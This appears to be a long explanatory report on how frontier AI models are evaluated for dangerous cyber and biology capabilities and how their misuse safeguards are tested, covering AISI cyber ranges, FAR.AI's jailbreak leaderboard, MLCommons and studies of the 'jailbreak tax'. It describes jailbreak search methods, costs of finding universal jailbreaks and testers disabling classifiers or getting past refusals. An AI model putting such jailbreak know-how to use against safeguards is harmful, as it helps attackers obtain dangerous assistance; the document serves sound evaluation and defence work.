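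standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates / √(number of tasks)

If success rates have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across tasks, the standard error with eight tasks is about 12 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 24 points either side of the average. With 70 tasks, it extends about 8 points. More attempts at the same eight tasks would give a more precise measure of the model's success on those tasks, but not on other expert tasks.

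### A whole attack in a simulated network

Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to combine many. The AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines spread over four sections of a corporate network. Its weaknesses form a chain of 32 steps, each opening the way to the next. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. According to its account of a later exercise, which covered 122 runs by seven models, AISI runs its agents inside virtual machines that separate them from the rest of its systems.

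Testers also have to clean up between attempts, or one model can get credit for another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had already made on a target. Companies face the same danger if they clean up badly after a break-in.

Claude Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April came from an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A capability result therefore applies to the version tested, and a developer can't assume it still holds after more training.

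Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April checkpoint couldn't complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts.

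### The safeguards and defences that were missing

AISI's April report on Mythos Preview doesn't list which of Anthropic's safeguards were off, but AISI described its usual practice when it disclosed the incident with agents in one of its cyber tests. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect hacking requests, "were deliberately disabled" and that the agents had internet access, as was standard in its cyber testing. The models in that incident kept any refusals the developers had trained into them, because they were not helpful-only versions. If AISI tested Mythos Preview in the same way, the model's cyber classifiers were off but it could still refuse requests.

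Even a model with few safeguards may refuse test tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering. AISI got past these refusals instead of counting them as failures.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, no software to detect suspicious activity on individual machines, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which is help a real attacker might not have. The evaluation therefore doesn't test choosing a target, getting in or staying hidden.

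### Budgets for tokens and attempts

A model that runs out of tokens scores the same as one that would never have solved the task. AISI has run its narrow tasks with limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt, and its ranges with 100 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ten models made five attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks with the 50-million limit. The scores of all ten were still rising at the end. The study measured how fast a score was rising at the limit as follows:

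g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

For example, if a model solves 60% of the tasks by 25 million tokens and 63% by 50 million, then g = 3 / 0.301 ≈ 10. If progress continued at that rate, ten times as many tokens would add about ten percentage points. The study treated a score as levelling off when g was below one percentage point.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off after completing few steps of the chain. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint levelled off after completing many, but on average it did not finish the full chain. A plateau can result from the model's own limits, a time limit, or a scaffold that handles long records badly.

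The right token budget depends on the attacker being modelled, because well-funded groups can afford longer runs than people with little money. But even a run of 100 million tokens is not very expensive. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Five runs of that length with Opus would cost about $425, which would hardly deter a criminal who expected to sell the data.

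Scores also depend on what the model learns between tries. In AISI's cyber tasks, models were told whether they had succeeded. This is fair for a theft, because a thief can usually tell whether he has the data. It would be less fair for a hard science question, because a novice without an answer key wouldn't get this feedback. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with such feedback and 9.3 points without it.

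Testers must also decide whether to spend a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. The study found that several short attempts helped most on question sets and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as software engineering. A network intrusion is closer to the second kind, since an attacker who starts again loses his progress. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool to avoid wasting runs. It keeps repeating tasks whose results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

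### Scoring complete and partial success

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text. For The Last Ones, AISI records both complete runs and the number of steps finished. In April, the average was 22 steps across ten attempts, but the attempts varied widely. Three were complete runs, which together account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16.

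Partial scores also give earlier warning. If a test suite records only complete attacks, models may seem to acquire the ability suddenly. AISI recommends breaking hard tasks into smaller ones or giving points for incomplete solutions, so testers can see how close a model is to a threshold.

Written answers are harder to score. AISI has experts write a rubric that lists what a correct or partly correct answer must contain. It then uses a language model to grade the answers and calibrates its grades against those of human experts. *FUSE*, which tests chemical and biological misuse, shows why this calibration is necessary. Its model grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as three experts, but its harmfulness scores were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. Such a grader is good enough to compare models, but not to decide whether one has crossed an absolute limit. If a regulator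 set the limit at 50 points, for example, an answer that the experts scored at 35 could exceed it.

### What three successes in ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between April and May, from 30% to 60%. With ten attempts each time, chance could explain much of the difference. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the observed result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

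Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap a good deal, though that alone doesn't prove that the two rates are the same. A direct comparison with Fisher's exact test is also inconclusive. If the checkpoints were equally good, there would be a 37% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction.

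The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower. But the results on The Last Ones alone don't establish that it is better, let alone twice as good.

These intervals account only for random variation between repeated runs on one simulated network. Another company's network might lack the kind of weakness the model exploits best, or have one that is easier to exploit. Finding out how much that matters requires testing on more simulated networks.

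The success rate for one attempt is also the wrong figure for many attackers. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, the chance that five all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Uncertainty about the success rate for a single attempt also makes the rate over five attempts uncertain. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 44% if the true single-attempt rate were 11%, and about 99% if it were 60%.

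The 30% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who gets one chance, perhaps because the victim will notice a failed attempt and close the hole. The 83% figure applies if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, as on an undefended range, but it is too high if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. For a criminal who attacks 100 similar companies once each, the useful figure is the expected number of successes, which is 30. For a skilled intruder who uses the model as an assistant, the number of steps the model finishes matters more.

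*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* similarly distinguishes a model's "reach", the share of tasks it solves in at least two separate attempts, from its "reliability", how often it succeeds at those tasks. Reach is more useful for judging what a patient attacker could do with the model, and reliability is more useful when the attacker has to avoid mistakes. On AISI's narrow tasks, newer models improved on both measures, with the largest gains on the harder tasks.

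### Human baselines

To interpret a success rate, testers need to know how hard the task is for people. For The Last Ones, AISI gives only its 20-hour estimate. Its evidence is better for the narrow tasks, because it timed experts on more than a third of them and used estimates for the rest.

AISI uses these times and a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. The newer estimate implies almost a sixfold increase over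 a year, compared with almost threefold under the earlier one.

The trend didn't depend much on any single model. Leaving one out moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are less reliable, because only six tasks take eight hours or more, few people have been timed on them, and other experts might be faster or slower. Testers also have to choose whether the people may use the internet, how long they get and whether they are paid for doing well. Models look more capable when they are compared with people who have little motivation and no internet access.

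### A threshold fixed before the test

If testers decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the scores, they can easily set the threshold to suit the result. In 2024, AISI said it wanted each danger threshold to have its own evaluations, and wanted to define in advance which results would cross it. It already wrote its methods, scoring rules and draft report before it had access to a model. The main exception was the final prompts, which testers have to adapt to the model.

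The Frontier Model Forum is less sure that developers should always do this. Testers often discover flaws in an experiment only when they run it, and a strict plan could stop them from fixing them. That's a good reason to allow changes, but it doesn't justify having no plan. If testers publish the original rule along with each change and the reason for it, readers can judge whether the change was convenient.

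The threshold also has to suit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer decides that one complete run of The Last Ones in ten attempts will trigger stronger safeguards. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the developer would miss it. With 30 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. To catch such a model, the developer would need to plan for 30 attempts or lower the threshold, for instance to completing a certain number of steps.

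### Biology, where testers can't run the attack

A simulated network lets a model do almost everything it would do in a real cyberattack. Biology has no equivalent, because testers can't ask a model to make a dangerous pathogen, and most of the work happens at a laboratory bench that a language model can't reach. Testers therefore measure what the model knows and how well it advises someone else.

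AISI uses more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models scored about 61% in biology, which is about 60% higher than the human score.

In another set of tasks, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. To check whether the scores matched real results, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. A proxy score needs this kind of check, but a protocol that a trained scientist can follow may still be too hard for a beginner.

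Troubleshooting questions are closer to what a beginner would need help with, because experiments often fail for reasons the instructions don't mention. AISI asks models to explain common failures, sometimes from photographs like those a novice might take. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 84%. A beginner with good advice would still need practical skill, equipment and materials.

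Multiple-choice questions are even further removed from actual harm. *FUSE* measured the hazardous knowledge of twelve commercial models with four-option questions, using a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. A model may pick a right answer that it couldn't have produced without seeing the options, so *FUSE* treats the result as an upper bound on unaided recall. Its framework also leaves out physical work and long autonomous projects. A high score in any of these tests is a reason to investigate further, but only trials with human participants can directly measure how much a model's advice helps people.

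### Three ways to assess a capability

The Frontier Model Forum divides capability assessments into three types, which differ in how much of the attack they cover:

| | Relative | Bottleneck | Threat simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Compare the model's scores with those of an earlier model | Test an ability that experts think attackers lack | Run a large part of the attack from start to finish |
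| Result that suggests low risk | The model is less capable than one already judged safe | At least one essential ability is still missing | The model adds little to the chance of success |
| Main weakness | General scores relate only loosely to harm | Experts may choose the wrong ability | The simulation may leave out real obstacles |
| Effort | Days | A few days to a couple of weeks | Too much to repeat for every model |

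AISI's comparison of downloadable models with models that companies keep on their own servers is a relative assessment. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the ranges. These results don't show that GLM-5.2 is as safe as those models. When a model is safe because of its safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum accepts it as a comparison only if the new model will have similar ones. Anthropic can filter requests to Opus and ban users, but nobody can do that for every copy of a model that people run on their own machines.

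Bottleneck assessments can be more informative about a specific danger. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, and a model can't supply that skill, developers have a reason to think the risk is low. They often compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices still do much worse on the essential tasks, the bottleneck probably remains.

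Even if the experts chose the right bottleneck, tests of single models can't rule out that an attacker could get past it by combining two models that each fail the assessment alone, one good at planning and the other at details.

The Last Ones comes closest to a threat simulation. Testers don't have to guess which step matters most, because the model has to complete the whole chain. But threat simulations have their own distortions. In a trial with novices, the organisers may provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find for himself. The Forum suggests that it might be better to run these expensive studies periodically, to measure the overall risk from current models, than before every release.

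Testers usually start with quick methods and move to more thorough ones when the results worry them. AISI's 2024 plan began with a few days of automated tests. A surprising result would lead to one or two weeks of work with more human effort, and a large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of expert testing. AISI didn't yet know how often the automated tests would miss something that the longer tests would have caught, and until someone measures that, a reassuring result from the first stage is weak evidence.

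### What current suites can no longer measure

By May 2026, the strongest models passed nearly all of AISI's narrow tasks, so the suite was no longer useful for comparing them. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

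AISI can therefore put only a rough lower limit on these models' time horizons. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, so a model that could reliably do 15-hour tasks and one that could reliably do 100-hour tasks might both get perfect scores.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models from different years comparable, but the published trend therefore shows what models can do on a small budget with a simple scaffold. The ranges are a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

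AISI expects that ranges without defences will also soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. RAND thinks that capture-the-flag tests, too, may be close to their limit and that evaluations need active defenders. AISI is building ranges with monitoring, detection software on each machine and defenders who respond during the attack. These would test whether a model can stay hidden, which The Last Ones does not.

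The security company Irregular has moved from testing models on single tasks to testing them on whole operations. Its *CyScenarioBench* organises scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. These failures suggest that single-task scores make a model look more dangerous than it is, since it may be able to do each step and still not complete the attack. Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, that single-task tests underestimate the risk of real operations. The gap between doing single tasks and completing an attack may not last, as Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a recent group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

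Biology tests have a similar problem. Every leading model that AISI had tested by late 2025 outperformed human experts on laboratory troubleshooting questions. Developers can no longer use those questions to argue that a model falls short of an expert and therefore doesn't remove the bottleneck. Harder questions would distinguish between models again, but they wouldn't show how much of a model's advice a novice could use.

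## How safeguards are tested

Before anyone can test a safeguard, the developer has to say what it is for. A company may want its model to help security staff look for weaknesses in their own networks, so an answer about hacking isn't always a failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore starts from the developer's claim about the safeguard and works towards deciding whether the evidence supports it. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers.

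### AISI's five steps

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must prevent, which it can usually take from its own rules. If those rules forbid using the model for cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. The statement should also specify the attackers and any assumptions about them. Testers could try to disprove a claim that no novice with a paid account can get help breaking into a company network, but a claim that the model is safe is too vague to test well.

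Next, the developer lists the safeguards it relies on. The UK AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal and filters, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the model, for instance by banning their accounts. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. These categories do not cover protection against theft of the model.

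Most tests cover only part of this list. For example, testers learn nothing about how well a developer's bans work if the developer gives them an account it has agreed not to ban.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement. Experts may attack the whole system or a single layer, and testers can also use automated attacks or fixed sets of harmful requests. The institute wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. That seems wise, since a developer testing its own product has a reason to stop looking for weaknesses early.

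The developer also needs a plan to retest after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the original claim. The institute would like developers to show this reasoning to outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how good a result has to be. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this a key challenge, because a developer can't set a release threshold until it has chosen what to measure.

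### Four measures of strength

| Measure | What testers report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of harmful requests on which an attack gets an answer that the grader counts as a success | How hard the attack was to find, and whether the model would have answered anyway |
| Number of universal jailbreaks | How many attacks work on most requests in a field | Attacks that fall just short of the threshold, and how much the successful ones resemble each other |
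| Expert time | The hours a skilled attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak | Differences in skill, and how quickly others can copy the attack |
| Cost | The money spent on queries to find a universal jailbreak | The attacker's labour, the cost of building tools, and accounts lost to bans |

These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose testers try ten attacks on each of two models. On the first model, one attack gets answers to every request and the other nine get none, so the average attack success rate is 10%. On the second, all ten attacks get answers to the same 30% of requests, so the average is 30%, but none of the attacks is a universal jailbreak. An attacker who needs help with every step of a long project could get it from the first model but probably not from the second.

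Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published rates, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a success. Some count any answer without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that does what the attacker asked. Many attacks also have adjustable settings, and a published rate may apply to only one setting.

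### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compared the flagship models of four companies by the number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests in which the information itself is dangerous, and half state a harmful aim openly. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical request. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial knowledge. FAR.AI therefore also tested the models without a jailbreak, and they refused almost every request in those two fields.

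The attacks came from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes a three-round procedure that needs fewer. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests in the field, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and field. The first round should discard few good attacks, because an attack with an independent 75% chance of success on each request would pass it about 97% of the time.

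| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly left out the building blocks that don't help. He doesn't seem to have found a different kind of weakness, because both sets of attacks did well in the same fields on the same models. The $58 figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who already knows what tends to work.

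FAR.AI got the $58 by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Its other estimate follows an attacker who stops at the first confirmed success, and comes to between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Both ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing.)

The two methods differ on where Grok is weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the average cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at only $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four fields under the other method. This may be because only the average counts near-copies of a jailbreak separately, so many similar cyber jailbreaks would lower the average more than the other estimate. The models' ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions, so it is more reliable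 than the cost estimates.

A newer version of a model can be harder to jailbreak in some fields but not in others. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, *AI Security Leaderboard* reports about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. An average over all five fields would have hidden the improvement in biology.

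Safeguards that score well on one company's model also do little to stop an attacker who can use another company's. Someone who fails to get help from Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, if it is capable enough for their purpose.

### What "none found" means

Nobody has bought a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for $14,200. FAR.AI calculated that figure from its failures, using the same rule as the bound for 30 failed attempts. If none of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks works, then with 95% confidence no more than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work. An attacker who tries them at random should therefore expect to go through at least 333 before finding one. The bound on the cost is roughly

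price per query × queries needed to test each attack × (number of attacks tried / 3)

*AI Security Leaderboard* gives the same lower bound, $14,200, for all twelve combinations of model and field in which it found no jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5. The figure therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing more attacks without success would also have raised the bound without making the models any safer.

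The calculation applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's collection. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does, because they cost too much to run on this scale. It acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for the two models with no recorded failures. The test also didn't give the models tools or let them act as agents.

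An attack that succeeds on 70% of the requests in a field does not count as a universal jailbreak. That standard may be appropriate when an attacker needs dozens of answers, but someone who needs only three or four could accomplish a lot with a 70% success rate.

Grading errors make some of the zeros less reliable. An automated grader scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained, and counted it as a success only if all three scores reached a set level. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's biology successes, an attack that got a full answer to every biology request would score only 67%, below the threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks passed on Grok 4.3.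 Still, they weaken the evidence from finding no biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5.

The results for Anthropic and OpenAI probably aren't due to the grader missing successes. FAR.AI's reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from two of the companies' earlier models. The grader also counted only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so most of the jailbreaks found on Grok and Gemini are likely real.

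FAR.AI treats the attack set as a "Minimal Standard" that every leading model should meet. A model that fails it is open to attacks that other companies already block with publicly described defences. Passing means the model has withstood a large sample of common attacks, but it may still fail against a skilled person who spends a week on it.

### MLCommons and the plain request

Models almost always refuse the kind of requests FAR.AI used. The MLCommons benchmark (October 2026) covers a broader set, so its comparison of attacked requests with plain ones matters more. Maple and colleagues chose 24 requests for each of eleven types of harm, from hate and privacy violations to weapons of mass destruction. They graded the answers to plain and attacked requests the same way and reported results for eleven attacks.

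| Type of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

Compared with plain requests, the attacks made the models much less safe on weapons and slightly safer on sexual content. The models' unsafe rates on plain requests were lowest for violence and weapons, and the attacks removed most of that difference. Under attack, all eleven types of harm had unsafe rates between about 15% and 23%, so without the plain requests for comparison, the attacks would seem to work about equally well on weapons and sexual content.

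These rates don't describe ordinary use. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 prompts, kept only those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, and then favoured the ones that most of the models had handled safely. This left prompts on which a jailbreak could turn safe answers into unsafe ones.

The overall figure also combines very different models and attacks. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models but only 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and it was negative for three other large models. The two most effective categories of attack produced unsafe answers about a third of the time, while several others did so only 12% to 15% of the time. Real attackers will use the best attack they can find, so an average that includes weak attacks understates how often they could succeed.

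Maple and colleagues use a panel of language models as the shared grader. The panel scores whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives information that helps someone carry it out. For most types of harm, a top score on either scale means the answer is rated unsafe, so a model can fail by approving of a violent crime even if it doesn't help anyone commit it.

Compared with human labels on 859 answers to attacked requests, this grader accepted 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because it would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reports. The labeled set probably contained many more difficult cases than the full benchmark. Researchers therefore can't use these error rates to correct the published results.

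Grading both answers in the same way cancels the grader's errors only if it is wrong equally often in both conditions. Maple and colleagues say answers to attacked requests are harder to grade, so some of the 7.57-point gap could come from grading errors instead of the models. They don't treat the unsafe rates as precise, but they think the grader is stable enough to compare models.

Stricter grading reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Franco (2026) attacked two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 different harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak only when a majority of three judge models confirmed it. He wanted to exclude the borderline successes that a single judge tends to count. This rule is sensible for showing that a safeguard has failed but less suitable for showing that one has held, because every success the judges wrongly reject makes the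 safeguard look stronger.

The MLCommons results can't be combined with FAR.AI's into one ranking. For MLCommons, Maple and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, while FAR.AI tested models running on their developers' servers, where the developers can add filters and monitoring.

### Expert time and the ability of the model

Automated tests run the same attacks on every model, while an expert can design an attack for a particular system. The time this takes is a rough measure of how well the safeguards resist a skilled person. In AISI's comparison of two systems released six months apart, testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

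That is a large improvement, but the two times measure somewhat different work. The testers broke the earlier system with a weakness that was already public, while for the later system they had to develop a new attack. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore reflect what other people had published by the time of each test.

Biological misuse is also among the best-defended areas. AISI found much less progress in other fields, at some companies, and in models that people can download and modify, and coverage was uneven even within one field. A company's seven-hour result for biology is not evidence that it protects well against requests for help with hacking.

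AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but those tests covered models released up to October 2025. FAR.AI found none for two newer models, so the results don't contradict each other. AISI's experts could also spend hours inventing an attack for one system, whereas FAR.AI used attacks fixed in advance. The newer models may be much harder to jailbreak, but FAR.AI's test can't show that AISI's experts would fail against them.

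AISI found almost no relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097), although a more capable model might be expected to recognize tricks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. A capable model can even be easier to attack if the system that monitors it has not improved along with it.

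AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. FAR.AI's results fit this conclusion. All four models were their companies' flagships, yet the number of universal jailbreaks ranged from none to several hundred. FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

### Whether the answers would be any use

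None of these scores measures whether the answers would let anyone complete a dangerous task. AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. AISI reports that the answers it got with its own universal jailbreaks were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards, but it's possible that only a specialist could use them.

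FAR.AI didn't test whether the answers were accurate. The staff who checked its grader were not specialists in the five fields, and for technical requests they were told to judge whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess. The grader checked answers against lists of content taken from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer got a step in a chemical process wrong, an answer with the same mistake could have earned credit for it.

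The UK AI Security Institute also uses capability evaluations and threat models to estimate risk. FAR.AI plans to include more capability assessment in later versions of its leaderboard.

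## Experiments that measure refusal and ability together

When a jailbroken model gives a useless answer, it may still be partly refusing, or the jailbreak may have made it worse at the task. An ordinary jailbreak test can't distinguish these causes, so researchers have to hold ability constant to measure refusal, or hold refusal constant to measure ability.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured refusal and ability together because they doubted the success rates other researchers published. Papers on new jailbreaks often claimed success on almost every request. The inventors of one attack reported that it worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

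### Holding willingness constant

Souly and colleagues collected 37 jailbreaks and ran two experiments. In one, they applied each jailbreak to 313 forbidden requests and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so a jailbreak can't make it more willing. If its answers get worse, the jailbreak must have reduced its ability.

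In the other experiment, they used the same jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from a general-knowledge test. GPT-4o refuses harmful requests, but nothing in these questions called for refusal, so any change in its score also had to come from a change in ability.

The jailbreaks that overcame the most refusals in three safety-trained models also tended to worsen Dolphin's answers and lower GPT-4o's scores the most. This may be partly because some jailbreaks garbled the prompts too much for the models to understand. Souly and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and a model that can't understand a prompt will neither use those phrases nor answer well.

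The damage gives little protection against an attacker who tries more than one jailbreak. An attacker who used all 37 jailbreaks on each request and kept the best answer would average between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on each of the three safety-trained models.

### Harmless problems that look forbidden

Answers to harmful questions are difficult to grade, even for experts. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using problems with known answers and getting models to treat them as forbidden. The problems were 1,000 school mathematics problems, a harder set of competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity.

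The researchers made a model refuse in three ways. They gave it a standing instruction not to discuss the subject, trained it further to refuse, or reworded the problems to sound sinister, for example by having it count bombs instead of apples. The strange wording might have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and used the model's results on those as the baseline.

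They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without safeguards

Accuracy under the jailbreak is measured only on the problems the model answered, so a refusal lowers the attack's success rate without raising the tax. Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under an attack with a 91% tax, it solved only about 8% of the problems it answered.

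The tax on accuracy depended mostly on the type of attack. Further training and attacks that put many examples in the prompt reduced accuracy only slightly, while attacks that used another language model to rewrite the request reduced it by up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the sinister problems because of its own safety training, the tax reached 26%, although some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Refusal training can't have caused the losses, because the least damaging attacks restored nearly all of a model's accuracy.

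An attack's success rate did not predict its jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax did not consistently fall as Llama models grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or consistently rise as the mathematics got harder.

Their formula compares a jailbroken model's accuracy on the problems it answered with its original accuracy on all the problems. One attack got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biosecurity questions, and if those were the easy ones, the formula would understate the tax.

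### What newer models lose

A year later, researchers at Anthropic found that the tax did fall as models improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, rather than from academic papers. The researchers tried ten ways of putting the questions with each jailbreak and kept the highest score, because an attacker would look for the way that worked best.

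Under jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

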